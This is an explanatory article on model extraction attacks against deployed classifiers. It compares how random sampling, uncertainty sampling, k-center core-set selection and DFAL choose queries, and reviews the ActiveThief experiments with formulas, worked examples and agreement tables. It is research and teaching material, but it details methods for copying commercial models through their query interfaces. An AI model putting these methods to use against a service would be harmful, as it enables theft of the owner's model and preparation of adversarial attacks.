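# Choosing queries for classifier extraction: uncertainty sampling and core-set selection compared with random sampling

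## Copying a classifier with a limited number of queries

A model extraction attack, also known as model stealing, copies a machine-learning model without access to its parameters or training data. The attacker sends inputs to the model, collects its answers, and trains a second model on both. The usual target is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as "truck" for a photograph or "favourable" for a film review. Companies run such models on their own servers and charge for each query. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) credit Tramèr and colleagues with introducing the attack in 2016. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) counted 97 papers with methods for copying a model's behaviour, 47 of them on image classifiers.

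Attackers have a reason to send few queries, since each one costs money or counts towards a usage limit. They can choose those queries with active learning, the branch of machine learning that studies which examples to label when labels are expensive. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ACTIVETHIEF*, built an extraction attack on active-learning rules and argued that careful selection reduces the number of queries it needs. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, concluded nearly the opposite, that having data like the victim's own matters more than the policy for picking queries. Much of the disagreement depends on what the attacker starts with and how the saving in queries is measured.

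### What the attacker starts with

The classifier under attack is the victim model, and the attacker's copy is the substitute model. Other papers call the victim the "target" or "secret" model. The attacker can only submit inputs to the victim and read its outputs.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two motives for copying a classifier, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a working classifier without the expense of building one. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a local copy to help prepare a further attack, such as one using adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err.

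The query budget, B, is the total number of queries the attacker may send. Budgets in the image papers run from under 10,000 to over a million. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that the experimenters chose these limits, and that a substitute may stop improving well before it reaches them. Query fees are only part of the reason to economise. At the 2019 Amazon price listed by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, a hundredth of a cent per online query, 30,000 queries cost three dollars. Rate limits also matter, as does the cost of having people label the images instead. Shafran and colleagues put that cost at about 2,400 dollars for all 60,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An attacker who needs 3,000 queries saves money as long as each costs less than 80 cents. One who needs 20 million, as a well-known attack with purely synthetic images does, saves money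 only if each costs less than 0.012 cents.

What the victim returns also varies. The barest answer is a top-1 label, the name of the predicted class and nothing else. Some services add a score for that class, or give a top-k answer, which lists the k likeliest classes with their scores. A probability output gives a number for every class. Suppose a victim sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. "Dog" is a top-1 label; "dog 0.50, fox 0.45, cat 0.05" is a probability output, and it shows in addition that the picture lies near the border between dogs and foxes. The extra numbers enter the training of the substitute directly. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy

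$$H(y,\hat f(x)) = -\sum_k y_k \log \hat f(x)_k ,$$

where $\hat f(x)_k$ is the probability that the substitute gives to class k and y is the victim's answer. With a top-1 label, y is 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, so a single term of the sum survives. With a probability output, every class contributes.

The queries come from a pool of unlabeled inputs, which some papers call the thief dataset. Pools differ in how closely they resemble the victim's training data. For a victim trained on CIFAR-10, other CIFAR-10 images form an in-distribution pool. CINIC-10, which covers the same ten classes with a different mix of images, is a related pool, and photographs of house numbers are an unrelated one. Some attackers use no real data and query with generated images or noise. Pal and colleagues used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, without their labels, for every image victim they attacked, and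 Wikipedia text for classifiers of reviews and news.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. When the victim was trained on one half of a dataset and the attacker holds the other half, Oliynyk and colleagues count the pool as in-distribution, though they note that others reserve the term for the training data. An "unrelated" pool may also share a few classes with the victim's task. The type of pool still matters, however. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, ran one attack with several pools against the same CIFAR-10 victim, sending 10,000 randomly chosen queries each time. The substitute predicted the same class as the victim on 91.0% of test images with CIFAR-10 queries, 84.7% with CINIC-10 queries and 73.4% with generated images as queries.

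Shafran and colleagues define an attacker by its in-distribution data, the other data it can use, and its policy for selecting queries. They criticize published attacks for varying all three at once, which makes it hard to tell whether a good result came from the policy or from informative data.

### The loop

The attack of Pal and colleagues shows the procedure into which selection rules fit.

1. The attacker draws a seed set from the pool at random, because no substitute exists yet to guide the choice.
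2. They send the seed inputs to the victim and record the answers.
3. They train a substitute on everything the victim has answered so far.
4. They run the substitute on the rest of the pool, which gives each remaining input a vector of predicted probabilities.
5. From those predictions a selection rule picks the next batch.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat until the budget runs out, and each repetition is called a round. Random sampling, the baseline for every comparison, needs no rounds because the attacker draws all the queries uniformly from the pool and trains once.

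Step 4 uses no victim queries. The attacker scores the pool with their own model, so the victim's owner never sees, or charges for, the inputs that the rule passes over. In a run with a budget of 20,000, Pal and colleagues set aside 20% of the queries for validation and spent 10% on the seed set, so the rule selected only 14,000 queries (70%), or 1,400 in each of ten rounds. Scoring a pool of 100,000 images before each batch takes roughly 900,000 predictions, none of them from the victim. The method instead requires more computation, since they retrained the substitute from scratch in every round.

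Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, write the aim of all this as an optimisation problem:

$$Q^{*} = \underset{Q \subset \mathcal{X},\ |Q| \le B}{\arg\max}\ I(Q;\mathcal{M}),$$

that is, among all sets Q of at most B inputs, find the one whose answers give the most information I about the victim $\mathcal{M}$. Nobody can compute I without already knowing the victim. Practical rules put an estimate in its place, such as how unsure the substitute is about an input or how far the input lies from those already queried. In the early rounds that estimate comes from a substitute with only a couple of thousand answers behind it.

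### A labeller that is itself a model

Active learning with human labels follows almost the same steps as extraction. *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (2018) describes uncertainty sampling as starting with a random seed set, then repeatedly picking the input the current model is least certain about, getting its label and retraining. Chandrasekaran and colleagues worked out the formal parallel between active learning and extraction, mainly for classifiers simpler than deep networks. But several things change when the labeller is a model rather than a person.

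Unlike human annotators, who may tire or disagree about the same picture, a victim model normally gives the same answer to the same input, even when that answer is wrong. There is therefore no random label noise to average out, unless the owner adds some deliberately. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues simulated a service that randomises some of its answers, the cost of extracting a halfspace, a classifier with one flat boundary, rose from $0.09 to $3.65 at Amazon's prices.

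A classifier also returns a label for any input, so a digit classifier shown a photograph of a dog will return a digit, where a person would object. An attacker can therefore query with an unrelated pool. Ordinary active learning usually assumes that the pool and the test inputs come from the same distribution, and that assumption no longer holds. An input that leaves the substitute very unsure may be informative about the victim's task, or it may just be unlike the inputs in that task.

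Shafran and colleagues doubt that a few well-chosen queries are enough to copy complex models, because the same methods have brought only limited gains in active learning. They cite improvements on CIFAR-10 of at most 7% when 5% of the dataset is labeled, and at most 5% when 10% is labeled. These figures are a reasonable prior for in-distribution pools, but they carry over less well to unrelated pools, which contain more useless inputs for a selection rule to avoid and more unusual ones that it may wrongly select.

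### Agreement and accuracy

Two scores describe how good a substitute is. Write f for the victim, $\hat f$ for the substitute, and take N test inputs $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$. Then

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\big), \qquad \text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i) = y_i\big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, rewards the substitute for copying the victim's mistakes. Accuracy penalises it for the same thing. A thief mostly cares about accuracy, while an attacker on reconnaissance needs agreement.

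A substitute's accuracy and its agreement with the victim can differ. In one experiment in *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.61% accuracy, using 45,000 in-distribution queries and a substitute pretrained on ImageNet. The substitute reached 96.67% accuracy but agreed with the victim only 93.50% of the time. It gave the same label as the victim on 98.4% of the images the victim classified correctly and 21.1% of those it misclassified.

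This kind of attack cannot reach full agreement with the target. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the same answers for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The models agreed with one another on about 93.4% of test images, and fixing both sources of randomness raised that only to 93.7%. On such a task, a substitute that agrees with its target on 93% of test images therefore has almost no room to improve, whatever rule chose its queries.

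An experimenter can measure agreement between the substitute and its victim on test data from the victim's own distribution. An attacker with a poor pool of inputs can badly misjudge it. For example, Oliynyk and colleagues trained a substitute on 1,000 generated images, and it agreed with its victim on 91.2% of held-out generated images but only 66.3% of real test images.

### Query saving

An agreement figure means little without the budget behind it, as *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) stresses for extraction results generally. To compare a selection rule with random sampling, fix a level of agreement and ask how many queries each needs to reach it. If the rule needs $B_{\text{sel}}$ and random sampling needs $B_{\text{rand}}$, then

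$$\text{query saving} = 1 - \frac{B_{\text{sel}}}{B_{\text{rand}}} .$$

Active-learning papers usually divide the number of labels random sampling needs by the number active learning needs for the same error. *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* calls this ratio data efficiency. The fraction of labels saved is 1 minus the inverse of the data efficiency. *STREAMLINE* (2023) gives the example of a method that needs 100 labels where random sampling needs 200, so its efficiency is 2 and the saving is 50%. If the efficiency is below 1, the saving is negative, which *Benchmarking Multi-Domain Active Learning on Image Classification* (2023) counts as failure.

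Extraction papers more often report a different quantity, the gain in agreement at a fixed budget. The results of Pal and colleagues for a traffic-sign classifier (trained on the GTSRB dataset) show how much the two quantities differ. The selection rule here is k-center, which picks inputs far from those already chosen. The last two columns are not in the paper and were calculated by linear interpolation between its figures for random sampling.

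| Budget | Agreement, random | Agreement, k-center | Gain (points) | Queries random sampling needs to match k-center | Query saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 67.72% | 70.89% | 3.17 | about 11,600 | 14% |
| 15,000 | 77.71% | 81.03% | 3.32 | about 22,900 | 35% |
| 20,000 | 79.49% | 83.59% | 4.10 | about 29,300 | 32% |
| 25,000 | 82.14% | 85.81% | 3.67 | more than 30,000 | more than 16% |

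The gain over random sampling is almost the same at 10,000 and 15,000 queries, a little over three points, but the number of queries saved more than doubles because the curve for random sampling flattens. Between 10,000 and 15,000 queries, random sampling improves by ten points of agreement, so it makes up a three-point deficit quickly. Between 25,000 and 30,000 it improves by only 1.7 points, so making up the same deficit takes many more queries. The number of queries saved is roughly the gain divided by the slope of this curve. A gain of one or two points on the flat part of the curve can therefore save an attacker many queries, but a chance fluctuation of the same size will appear to save just as many.

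In the last row, random sampling never reached 85.81% within the budgets tested, so the figures give only a lower bound. *STREAMLINE* has the same problem at high accuracies, where its method did best but could not be compared with random sampling.

The definition also assumes that agreement rises steadily with the budget, but measured agreement sometimes falls. In Pal and colleagues' experiments on IMDB, a set of film reviews, random sampling reached 78.79% agreement with 15,000 queries, 74.70% with 20,000 and 80.71% with 25,000. By interpolation, random sampling reaches 78% at about 14,400 queries and again at about 22,700. *Benchmarking Multi-Domain Active Learning on Image Classification* uses the first point at which random sampling reaches the target. *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* uses the largest number of labels at which the error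 expected over many runs has not yet fallen below the target. A rule that reached 78% with 12,000 queries would save 17% against the first crossing and 47% against the second.

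## How random, uncertainty, core-set and boundary-based selection work

All the standard selection rules except random sampling use the current substitute. Uncertainty sampling measures how evenly the substitute spreads its probability over the classes, k-center selection measures how far an input lies from those already queried, and DFAL measures how close an input lies to the border between two classes. All three come from research on human labelling, and Pal and colleagues changed some of them for extraction.

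Below, $p_k(x)$ is the probability the substitute assigns to class k for input x, K is the number of classes, U is the set of pool inputs not yet queried, S is the set of inputs already queried, and m is the number of queries in a batch.

### Random sampling

A random query set has roughly the same mix of classes and share of unusual inputs as the pool. Random selection needs no computation to score inputs, and because it doesn't use the substitute model, a poor substitute can't affect which queries are chosen.

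Random selection handles rare classes poorly. If the victim gives a label to a share q of the pool, n random queries miss that label with probability $(1-q)^n$. Lewis and Gale (1994) started from this problem in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. When one text in 1,000 belongs to a class and the budget covers 500 labels, a random sample has about a 61% chance of containing only negative examples, and a classifier cannot learn from those alone.

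### Uncertainty sampling

Lewis and Gale used a classifier to estimate the probability that a news headline belonged to a category. They labeled the headlines with probabilities nearest 0.5, in batches of four, and retrained the classifier after each batch. They took two headlines each time from just above 0.5 and two from just below, so that exact duplicates could fill at most half the batch.

Lewis and Gale reported that random sampling sometimes needed 500 times as many labels as uncertainty sampling to reach the same quality. None of their categories covered more than 0.5% of the headlines, and random sampling does worst on rare categories. The comparison also had a weak baseline. In six of the ten categories, training on 999 selected headlines gave a better classifier than training on all 319,463, and Lewis and Gale suspected that their method of choosing word features worked badly with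 large training sets.

With three or more classes "nearest 0.5" no longer identifies the most doubtful input, and later work uses one of three scores:

$$\text{entropy: } H(x) = -\sum_{k} p_k(x)\log p_k(x)$$

$$\text{least confidence: } 1-\max_k p_k(x)$$

$$\text{margin: } p_{(1)}(x)-p_{(2)}(x)$$

Here $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest probabilities. The rule queries the m inputs with the highest entropy, the highest least-confidence score or the smallest margin. The three rankings are identical for two classes but can differ a good deal for more. For example, the predictions (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) have the same least-confidence score, but the first has the smaller margin (0.01 against 0.25) and the second has the higher entropy (1.04 against 0.74, in natural logarithms). Entropy also rises when many unlikely classes each get a little probability.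 With ten classes, a prediction of 70% for one class, with the rest split evenly among the other nine, has an entropy of 1.27, while a perfect tie between two classes has only 0.69. An attacker who wants queries on the border between two particular classes may therefore do better with the margin. Pal and colleagues used entropy.

Entropy is used because, if the substitute's probabilities were correct, H(x) would be the average amount of information in the victim's label for x. If the substitute gave one class 98%, the victim would nearly always return the label the substitute already predicts, and training on that input would change little. Correct probabilities are a strong assumption, since deep networks often give high probabilities to wrong answers.

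The cost is one pass of the substitute over the pool and a sort.

### Greedy k-center selection

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, treated the choice of a batch as core-set selection, which means finding a small subset of the data such that a model trained on it does nearly as well on the rest. They bounded the model's expected error by the sum of the gap between its error on the whole pool and its error on new data, its error on the labelled inputs, and the core-set loss, which is the difference between the average loss over the pool and the average loss over the labelled inputs. They argued that the first two tend to be small for deep image networks. The choice of inputs can reduce the core-set loss.

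Their theorem ties the core-set loss to geometry. Let δ be the covering radius, the largest distance from any input in the pool to its nearest labelled input. If the model fits every labelled input perfectly, then with probability at least $1-\gamma$

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i) \;\le\; \delta\,(\lambda_\ell+\lambda_\eta L K)+\sqrt{\frac{L^2\log(1/\gamma)}{2n}} ,$$

where n is the size of the pool, $\ell$ is the loss and L its maximum. The constants $\lambda_\ell$ and $\lambda_\eta$ limit how fast the loss and the true class probabilities can change as the input changes. The reasoning is that a model which is right about one input cannot be badly wrong about a close neighbour, as long as labels and losses vary smoothly. The number of labels does not appear on the right-hand side. A new label tightens the bound only if it shrinks δ.

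That leaves the problem of choosing m new centres so that the farthest input is as near as possible to a centre:

$$\min_{S_{\text{new}}:\,|S_{\text{new}}|\le m}\ \max_{x}\ \min_{s\in S\cup S_{\text{new}}}\Delta(x,s),$$

with Δ a distance. Exact solutions are NP-hard, so no known method finds them quickly for every large pool. The greedy method repeatedly takes

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x\in U}\ \min_{s\in S}\Delta(x,s),$$

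moves $x^{*}$ from U to S, and continues until it has m inputs. Its covering radius is at most twice the best possible one.

Sener and Savarese then refined the greedy answer with an integer-programming solver. The refined version can leave one in 10,000 unlabelled inputs uncovered, so that a few outliers don't determine the solution. To add 5,000 images to 10,000 labelled ones, computing distances took 104 seconds, the greedy step took 2 seconds and the solver took 244 seconds. The refinement improved accuracy slightly, but the greedy version alone also beat the other methods they tried. Pal and colleagues used the greedy version, which makes no allowance for outliers.

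They also changed the space in which the method measures distance. Sener and Savarese used the Euclidean distance between activations of the network's final fully connected layer, the raw numbers before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier preprint on the same attack, specify that their k-center rule works on the substitute's probability vectors:

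$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x\in U}\ \min_{s\in S}\ \lVert \hat f(x)-\hat f(s)\rVert_2^2 .$$

Softmax compresses large differences. Raw scores of (5, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 0) lie 5 apart, but the corresponding probability vectors, roughly (0.987, 0.007, 0.007) and (1, 0, 0), lie only 0.016 apart. Two very different photographs that the substitute confidently classifies as trucks therefore count as duplicates in the probability version, while the original version could keep them apart. The loss of detail is most severe with two classes, as in the film-review classifiers that Pal and colleagues attacked, because the probability vectors then lie on a single line and k-center can spread its queries only by the substitute's confidence.

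When k-center measures distances between probability vectors, two fully confident predictions of different classes are the farthest apart, at $\sqrt{2}$. So while some class has no labelled example, k-center favours confident predictions of that class. Once every class has one, the vector farthest from all of them is the perfectly even prediction, at a distance of $\sqrt{1-1/K}$, and k-center favours the inputs that entropy would rank highest. After picking one of these inputs, it avoids near-duplicates of it, which entropy does not.

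The covering argument is weaker in extraction than in ordinary active learning. The bound is on the average loss over the pool, and it applies to test inputs only if they come from the same distribution as the pool. An attacker who covers a pool of ImageNet photographs perfectly may still leave a traffic-sign classifier's test images far from any query. The smoothness condition is also a problem when the victim returns top-1 labels, because the probability of a given label then jumps from 0 to 1 at the border between classes. Two inputs with identical probability vectors can also get different labels from the victim, so a small radius in the space of these vectors does not guarantee a small loss.

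The method takes little compute, however. After each pick, the attacker computes one new distance for each remaining input. With a pool of about 100,000 inputs and 1,400 picks, each round requires about 140 million distances between short vectors.

### DFAL: distance to the decision boundary

For simple classifiers, theory supports querying inputs near the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. If the boundary moves towards the right place as labels accumulate, an input far from it will keep its predicted class and needs no label. *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks* (Ducoffe and Precioso, 2018) cites a proof that such rules can cut the number of labels exponentially in special cases. In a deep network, computing an input's exact distance to the boundary is intractable, as *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification* (2025) notes. Ducoffe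 and Precioso estimated it with an adversarial attack, which looks for a small change to the input that makes the network switch class. The smaller the change, the closer the input probably lies to the boundary.

The attack they chose is DeepFool, which needs no tuning. Take a two-class network with score g(x), whose sign gives the class. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point and steps to where that linear version changes sign:

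$$\delta_l=-\frac{g(x_l)}{\lVert\nabla g(x_l)\rVert_2^2}\,\nabla g(x_l),\qquad x_{l+1}=x_l+\delta_l .$$

The method repeats the step until the class changes. If the classifier is linear, one step reaches the boundary. For $g(x)=3x_1+4x_2-5$ and the point (3, 4), the score is 20 and the gradient is (3, 4), so the step is (−2.4, −3.2). The step ends at (0.6, 0.8), where the score is 0, and its length, 4, is the exact distance to the boundary. In a nonlinear network, the path may miss the nearest crossing, so its length is an upper bound on the distance.

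DFAL computes the altered version $\hat x$ of each candidate and queries the m inputs with the smallest $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2$. This ranking can differ from a ranking by entropy. If a network's output changes steeply, it may assign 99% probability to one class for an image that a tiny change would push into another. That image would rank near the bottom by entropy but near the top under DFAL.

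In the original method, each label provides two training examples. Ducoffe and Precioso add the altered copy $\hat x$ to the training set with the same label as x, reasoning that a change too small to matter to a person does not change the true class. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, DFAL needed 1,210 labels to match a small network trained on all the data, and core-set selection needed 1,810. But DFAL's 1,210 labels produced 2,410 training images, so some of its advantage probably came from the extra examples rather than better selection. *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification* suggests adding more altered copies, since a single one explores only a little of the boundary near each input.

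Pal and colleagues dropped the altered copies and trained only on the unaltered inputs that they sent to the victim. Keeping the copies would be risky in extraction, because the attacker needs the victim's own labels, and changes that fool one network often fool another. An altered image of a dog would keep the label "dog", but the victim might label it "fox", and checking would use up a query.

DFAL takes more computation than uncertainty sampling or greedy k-center because every candidate needs several gradient calculations. Ducoffe and Precioso took 127 seconds to select ten images from 800. At that rate, a pool of 100,000 would take over four hours per round, although the work is easy to split across processors. They limited the computation by scoring only a random subset of the pool in each round, whereas Pal and colleagues scored the whole pool.

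The core-set method took 785 to 892 seconds in the same test. Sener and Savarese handled 50,000 images in 360 seconds with a different solver, so the comparison seems to reflect the solver more than the methods. The comparison also does not apply to the greedy version of core-set selection.

DFAL also needs inputs that can change by small amounts, such as pixel values, and words cannot. Pal and colleagues left DFAL out of their experiments on text.

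### Thinning DFAL's candidates with k-center

Pal and colleagues noticed that DFAL finds inputs near the boundary but may pick many that are alike, while k-center spreads out its picks without measuring how useful each one is. Their combined rule uses DFAL to keep the ρ inputs nearest the boundary, then uses k-center to choose the m queries from those.

The combined rule is plain DFAL when ρ = m and plain k-center when ρ is as large as the remaining pool. Pal and colleagues set ρ to the total query budget. With a budget of 20,000 and a pool of 100,000, DFAL discards about four-fifths of the inputs in the first round, and k-center then takes 1,400 of the 20,000 that remain. A larger budget, such as 30,000, keeps more of the pool and so moves the combined rule closer to k-center.

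### A worked example

Suppose a victim classifier has three classes and the attacker has queried one input, a. The substitute now predicts (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for a. Four candidates remain, and the attacker can query two of them.

| Input | Substitute's prediction | Entropy | Least confidence | Margin | Distance to a | Distance to nearest centre after d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | 1.08 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
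| c | (0.42, 0.33, 0.25) | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| d | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 1.29 | – |
| e | (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.19 | 1.10 |

Entropy, least confidence and margin all pick b and c, whose entropies are close to 1.10, the maximum for three classes. The predictions for b and c are also almost the same. If the inputs are alike too, the victim will probably give both the same label, and the second query will add little to the first.

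K-center picks d, the candidate farthest from a. It then recomputes each distance to the nearer of a and d, and picks e, which is now the farthest. Entropy sampling would rank both low because the substitute is fairly sure of them. But if the victim labelled a as class 1, the attacker has no labelled example of classes 2 and 3, so a 90% prediction for either class deserves little trust. Querying d and e provides the first real evidence about both classes.

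The two batches have nearly the same covering radius. The farthest remaining input is 0.677 from its nearest centre after querying d and e, and 0.682 after querying b and c. Both b and c are near the middle of the triangle of possible predictions, so neither is very far from any corner. The best pair by this measure is b and d, at 0.675. Greedy selection gives a slightly larger radius, but in this example its queries are spread more widely over the classes.

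DFAL's choice depends on pixel distances, which cannot be worked out from the predictions. Suppose DeepFool needs changes of length 0.3 for b, 0.4 for c, 0.9 for e and 2.0 for d. DFAL alone picks b and c. The combined rule with ρ = 3 discards d, and k-center then picks e and then c, because c is slightly farther than b from its nearest centre. This batch contains one input from the uncertain region and one from a new class.

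### Redundant batches

Uncertainty sampling and DFAL score each input separately, using a substitute that stays fixed while the batch is chosen. If one input scores highly, so do others like it. Lewis and Gale considered a batch of one ideal, because the classifier could then learn from each label before choosing the next input. This is impractical for deep networks, since each round requires full retraining and a single example barely changes the result. The attack by Pal and colleagues used batches of up to 2,100 queries.

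Sener and Savarese tested whether better uncertainty scores would help by drawing queries with probability proportional to each image's true loss, which a real learner could not know. Random sampling still did better. They attributed this to correlated queries, and a map of CIFAR-10 images showed large areas that the loss-based rule had left unqueried. However, drawing at random in proportion to loss should reduce redundancy somewhat, so the failure may be partly due to the high share of hard and unusual images. Ducoffe and Precioso also found that rules which take the top scores did not always beat random sampling, and they too suggested correlated queries as the cause.

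An attacker can select fewer near-duplicate queries by using smaller batches and more rounds, but this requires more training. K-center avoids near-duplicates within a batch because each pick lowers the distance score of the points near it.

### Outliers

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2008) observed in *Active Learning with Sampling by Uncertainty and Density for Word Sense Disambiguation* that uncertainty sampling often fails by selecting outliers. They proposed also considering density, so that an input scores higher if many others are similar to it. In extraction, querying an outlier shows how the victim behaves in a region that contains no test inputs.

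K-center has a different weakness, because it always selects the input farthest from those already selected. When distance is measured between a network's activations, that input may be a corrupted photograph. Using probability vectors instead limits the damage because no two can be more than $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the photograph cannot be much more extreme than other inputs. However, its probability vector may look the same as that of a useful borderline case.

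Sener and Savarese tried avoiding unusual inputs by querying only cluster centres, which are typical by definition, but found this ineffective. They reasoned that the random seed set had already covered the typical inputs, leaving the tails of the distribution unsampled. A good selection rule has to include inputs from the tails, but in an unrelated pool, many of those inputs have nothing to do with the victim's task.

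### Poor scores from an undertrained substitute

Lewis and Gale thought the hardest requirement of their method might be estimating certainty reliably from very small training sets. When their three starting examples were a poor sample of the category, the rule took many rounds to find more positive examples, and the final classifier's quality varied noticeably between runs.

In Ducoffe and Precioso's experiments with a small network and 100 labelled MNIST digits, uncertainty sampling reached 58.0% accuracy, against 77.6% for random sampling. With 1,000 labels it was ahead, 96.4% to 95.3%. An early deficit matters less to an attacker with a seed set of 1,000 or more, although a harder victim model may need a larger seed set before the uncertainty scores become reliable.

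K-center also depends on the substitute. An undertrained network may place images of different classes close together, and covering its feature space evenly then does little to cover the task. Sener and Savarese saw their largest gains when they also trained on the unlabelled images, which they attributed to better features. An attacker holds the entire pool and could also train on it without sending a query. DFAL measures the distance to the substitute's boundary, which may be far from the victim's in the early rounds.

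### A class mix unlike the test distribution

Random queries from an in-distribution pool contain the classes in about the same proportions as the test set, but selected queries usually do not. If cats and dogs are hard to tell apart and trucks are easy to recognize, uncertainty sampling selects mostly cats and dogs for the training set.

A classifier learns how common each class is as well as what it looks like. Suppose a class makes up 10% of test inputs but 30% of the queries, and its members look the same in both. The substitute then overestimates the odds of that class by a factor of $(0.3/0.7)/(0.1/0.9)\approx 3.9$. If an input has a 25% probability of belonging to the class, the substitute puts it at 56%, which flips the prediction. This error affects only inputs near the border between classes. With enough queries there, the substitute would learn the border and stop depending on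 class frequencies, but a few thousand may not be enough. Lewis and Gale mention the related difficulty of estimating how frequent a rare class is, which is even harder when the training set is not a random sample.

Non-random queries also make it harder to judge the substitute's progress, because an attacker who tests it on the selected queries is testing it on hard or unusual cases. Pal and colleagues avoid this by drawing their validation queries at random.

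With an unrelated pool, random sampling loses its advantage because the pool's class mix need not match the test set's. Uniform noise is the most extreme case. When Pal and colleagues sent it to their image victims, the MNIST classifier labeled most of it "6" and the CIFAR-10 classifier labeled most of it "frog", while other labels almost never came up. A rule that searches for underrepresented classes, as k-center does by picking the most distant inputs, can correct some of that imbalance if the pool contains inputs that the victim assigns to the missing classes.

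## The case for active selection: the ActiveThief experiments

Later attacks on classifiers use ActiveThief, the attack by Pal and colleagues, as a baseline. *Army of Thieves* (2023), for instance, trains several substitutes together and reports higher agreement than ActiveThief on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The 2019 preprint of ActiveThief covers eight victims, four for images and four for text, and the 2020 conference paper covers six of them.

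### The argument for selecting queries

In the preprint, Pal and colleagues said that a practical attack has to work on deep networks, without knowledge of the victim's subject matter and within a limited query budget. They argued that every earlier attack failed at least one of these requirements. Querying with random noise worked on simple models but not on deep ones. An attack by Papernot and colleagues needed some inputs that resembled the victim's training data. Copycat CNN, which used unlabelled photographs as queries, had no query limit.

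ActiveThief meets the first two requirements with a large public pool. Pal and colleagues call it a "universal thief dataset" because the same ImageNet photographs can be used to extract both a digit classifier and a traffic-sign classifier. The attacker's query budget is too small to cover the whole pool, so a selection rule is needed to pick the most useful inputs.

Pal and colleagues give two main pieces of evidence for active selection. On every dataset they tested, at least one selection rule did as well as random sampling or better. They also found that querying 30% of the pool gave agreement with the target model comparable to querying all of it.

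### Victims, pools and training

Pal and colleagues trained all the victims themselves. The image victims sort handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs in 43 classes (GTSRB) and, in the preprint only, clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Two of the text victims judge whether a film review is favourable, one from single statements (MR) and the other from whole reviews (IMDB). The other two sort news items by topic (AG News) and, in the preprint only, questions by type (QC). IMDB has 25,000 test reviews, MR has about 1,000 statements and QC has 500 questions, so one percentage point of agreement on QC is five questions.

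The image pool has 100,000 ImageNet photographs, plus 20,000 more for validation queries. The text pool has 80,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, plus 9,000 more for validation. Agreement was consistently lower when Pal and colleagues used CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet as the image pool. In the main experiments, the victim returned only its top-1 label. In a few extra runs it returned probabilities, and agreement was much higher for some victims.

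Budgets run from 10,000 to 30,000 queries in steps of 5,000. With 20% of each budget reserved for validation and 10% used for the seed set, each of the ten batches has 700 queries at the smallest budget and 2,100 at the largest. In every round, Pal and colleagues trained the substitute for up to 1,000 passes over the data and kept the version that scored best on the validation queries.

The substitute has the same architecture as the victim, a network with 12 convolutional layers for images and a smaller convolutional network for text. Pal and colleagues matched the architectures so that this choice would not affect the comparison of selection rules. A real attacker may have to guess the victim's architecture, and a bad guess can lower agreement more than a good selection rule raises it. For one traffic-sign victim, a substitute of the same depth trained on the full pool reached 95.02% agreement,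 while a substitute with twice as many convolution blocks reached 86.88%. Pal and colleagues did not test whether the selection rules keep their ranking when the architectures differ.

### Agreement on image classifiers

The random sampling row gives agreement in per cent, and the other rows give the difference from random sampling in percentage points. The differences and averages are calculated from the published figures. The "Combined" rule shortlists inputs with DFAL and then picks among them with k-center.

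| Victim | Rule | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random | 91.64% | 95.19% | 95.90% | 97.48% | 97.36% | – |
| | Uncertainty | +3.00 | +2.24 | +0.87 | −0.19 | +0.02 | +1.19 |
| | K-center | +4.16 | +0.47 | +0.57 | +0.33 | +0.59 | +1.22 |
| | DFAL | +4.11 | +0.40 | +0.94 | +0.26 | +0.44 | +1.23 |
| | Combined | +3.76 | +2.45 | +1.75 | +0.12 | +0.82 | +1.78 |
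| CIFAR-10 | Random | 63.75% | 68.93% | 71.38% | 75.33% | 76.82% | – |
| | Uncertainty | −0.39 | +0.52 | +1.61 | −1.11 | −0.07 | +0.11 |
| | K-center | +0.45 | +2.02 | +1.59 | −0.62 | +1.44 | +0.98 |
| | DFAL | −1.26 | −0.56 | +0.14 | +2.08 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
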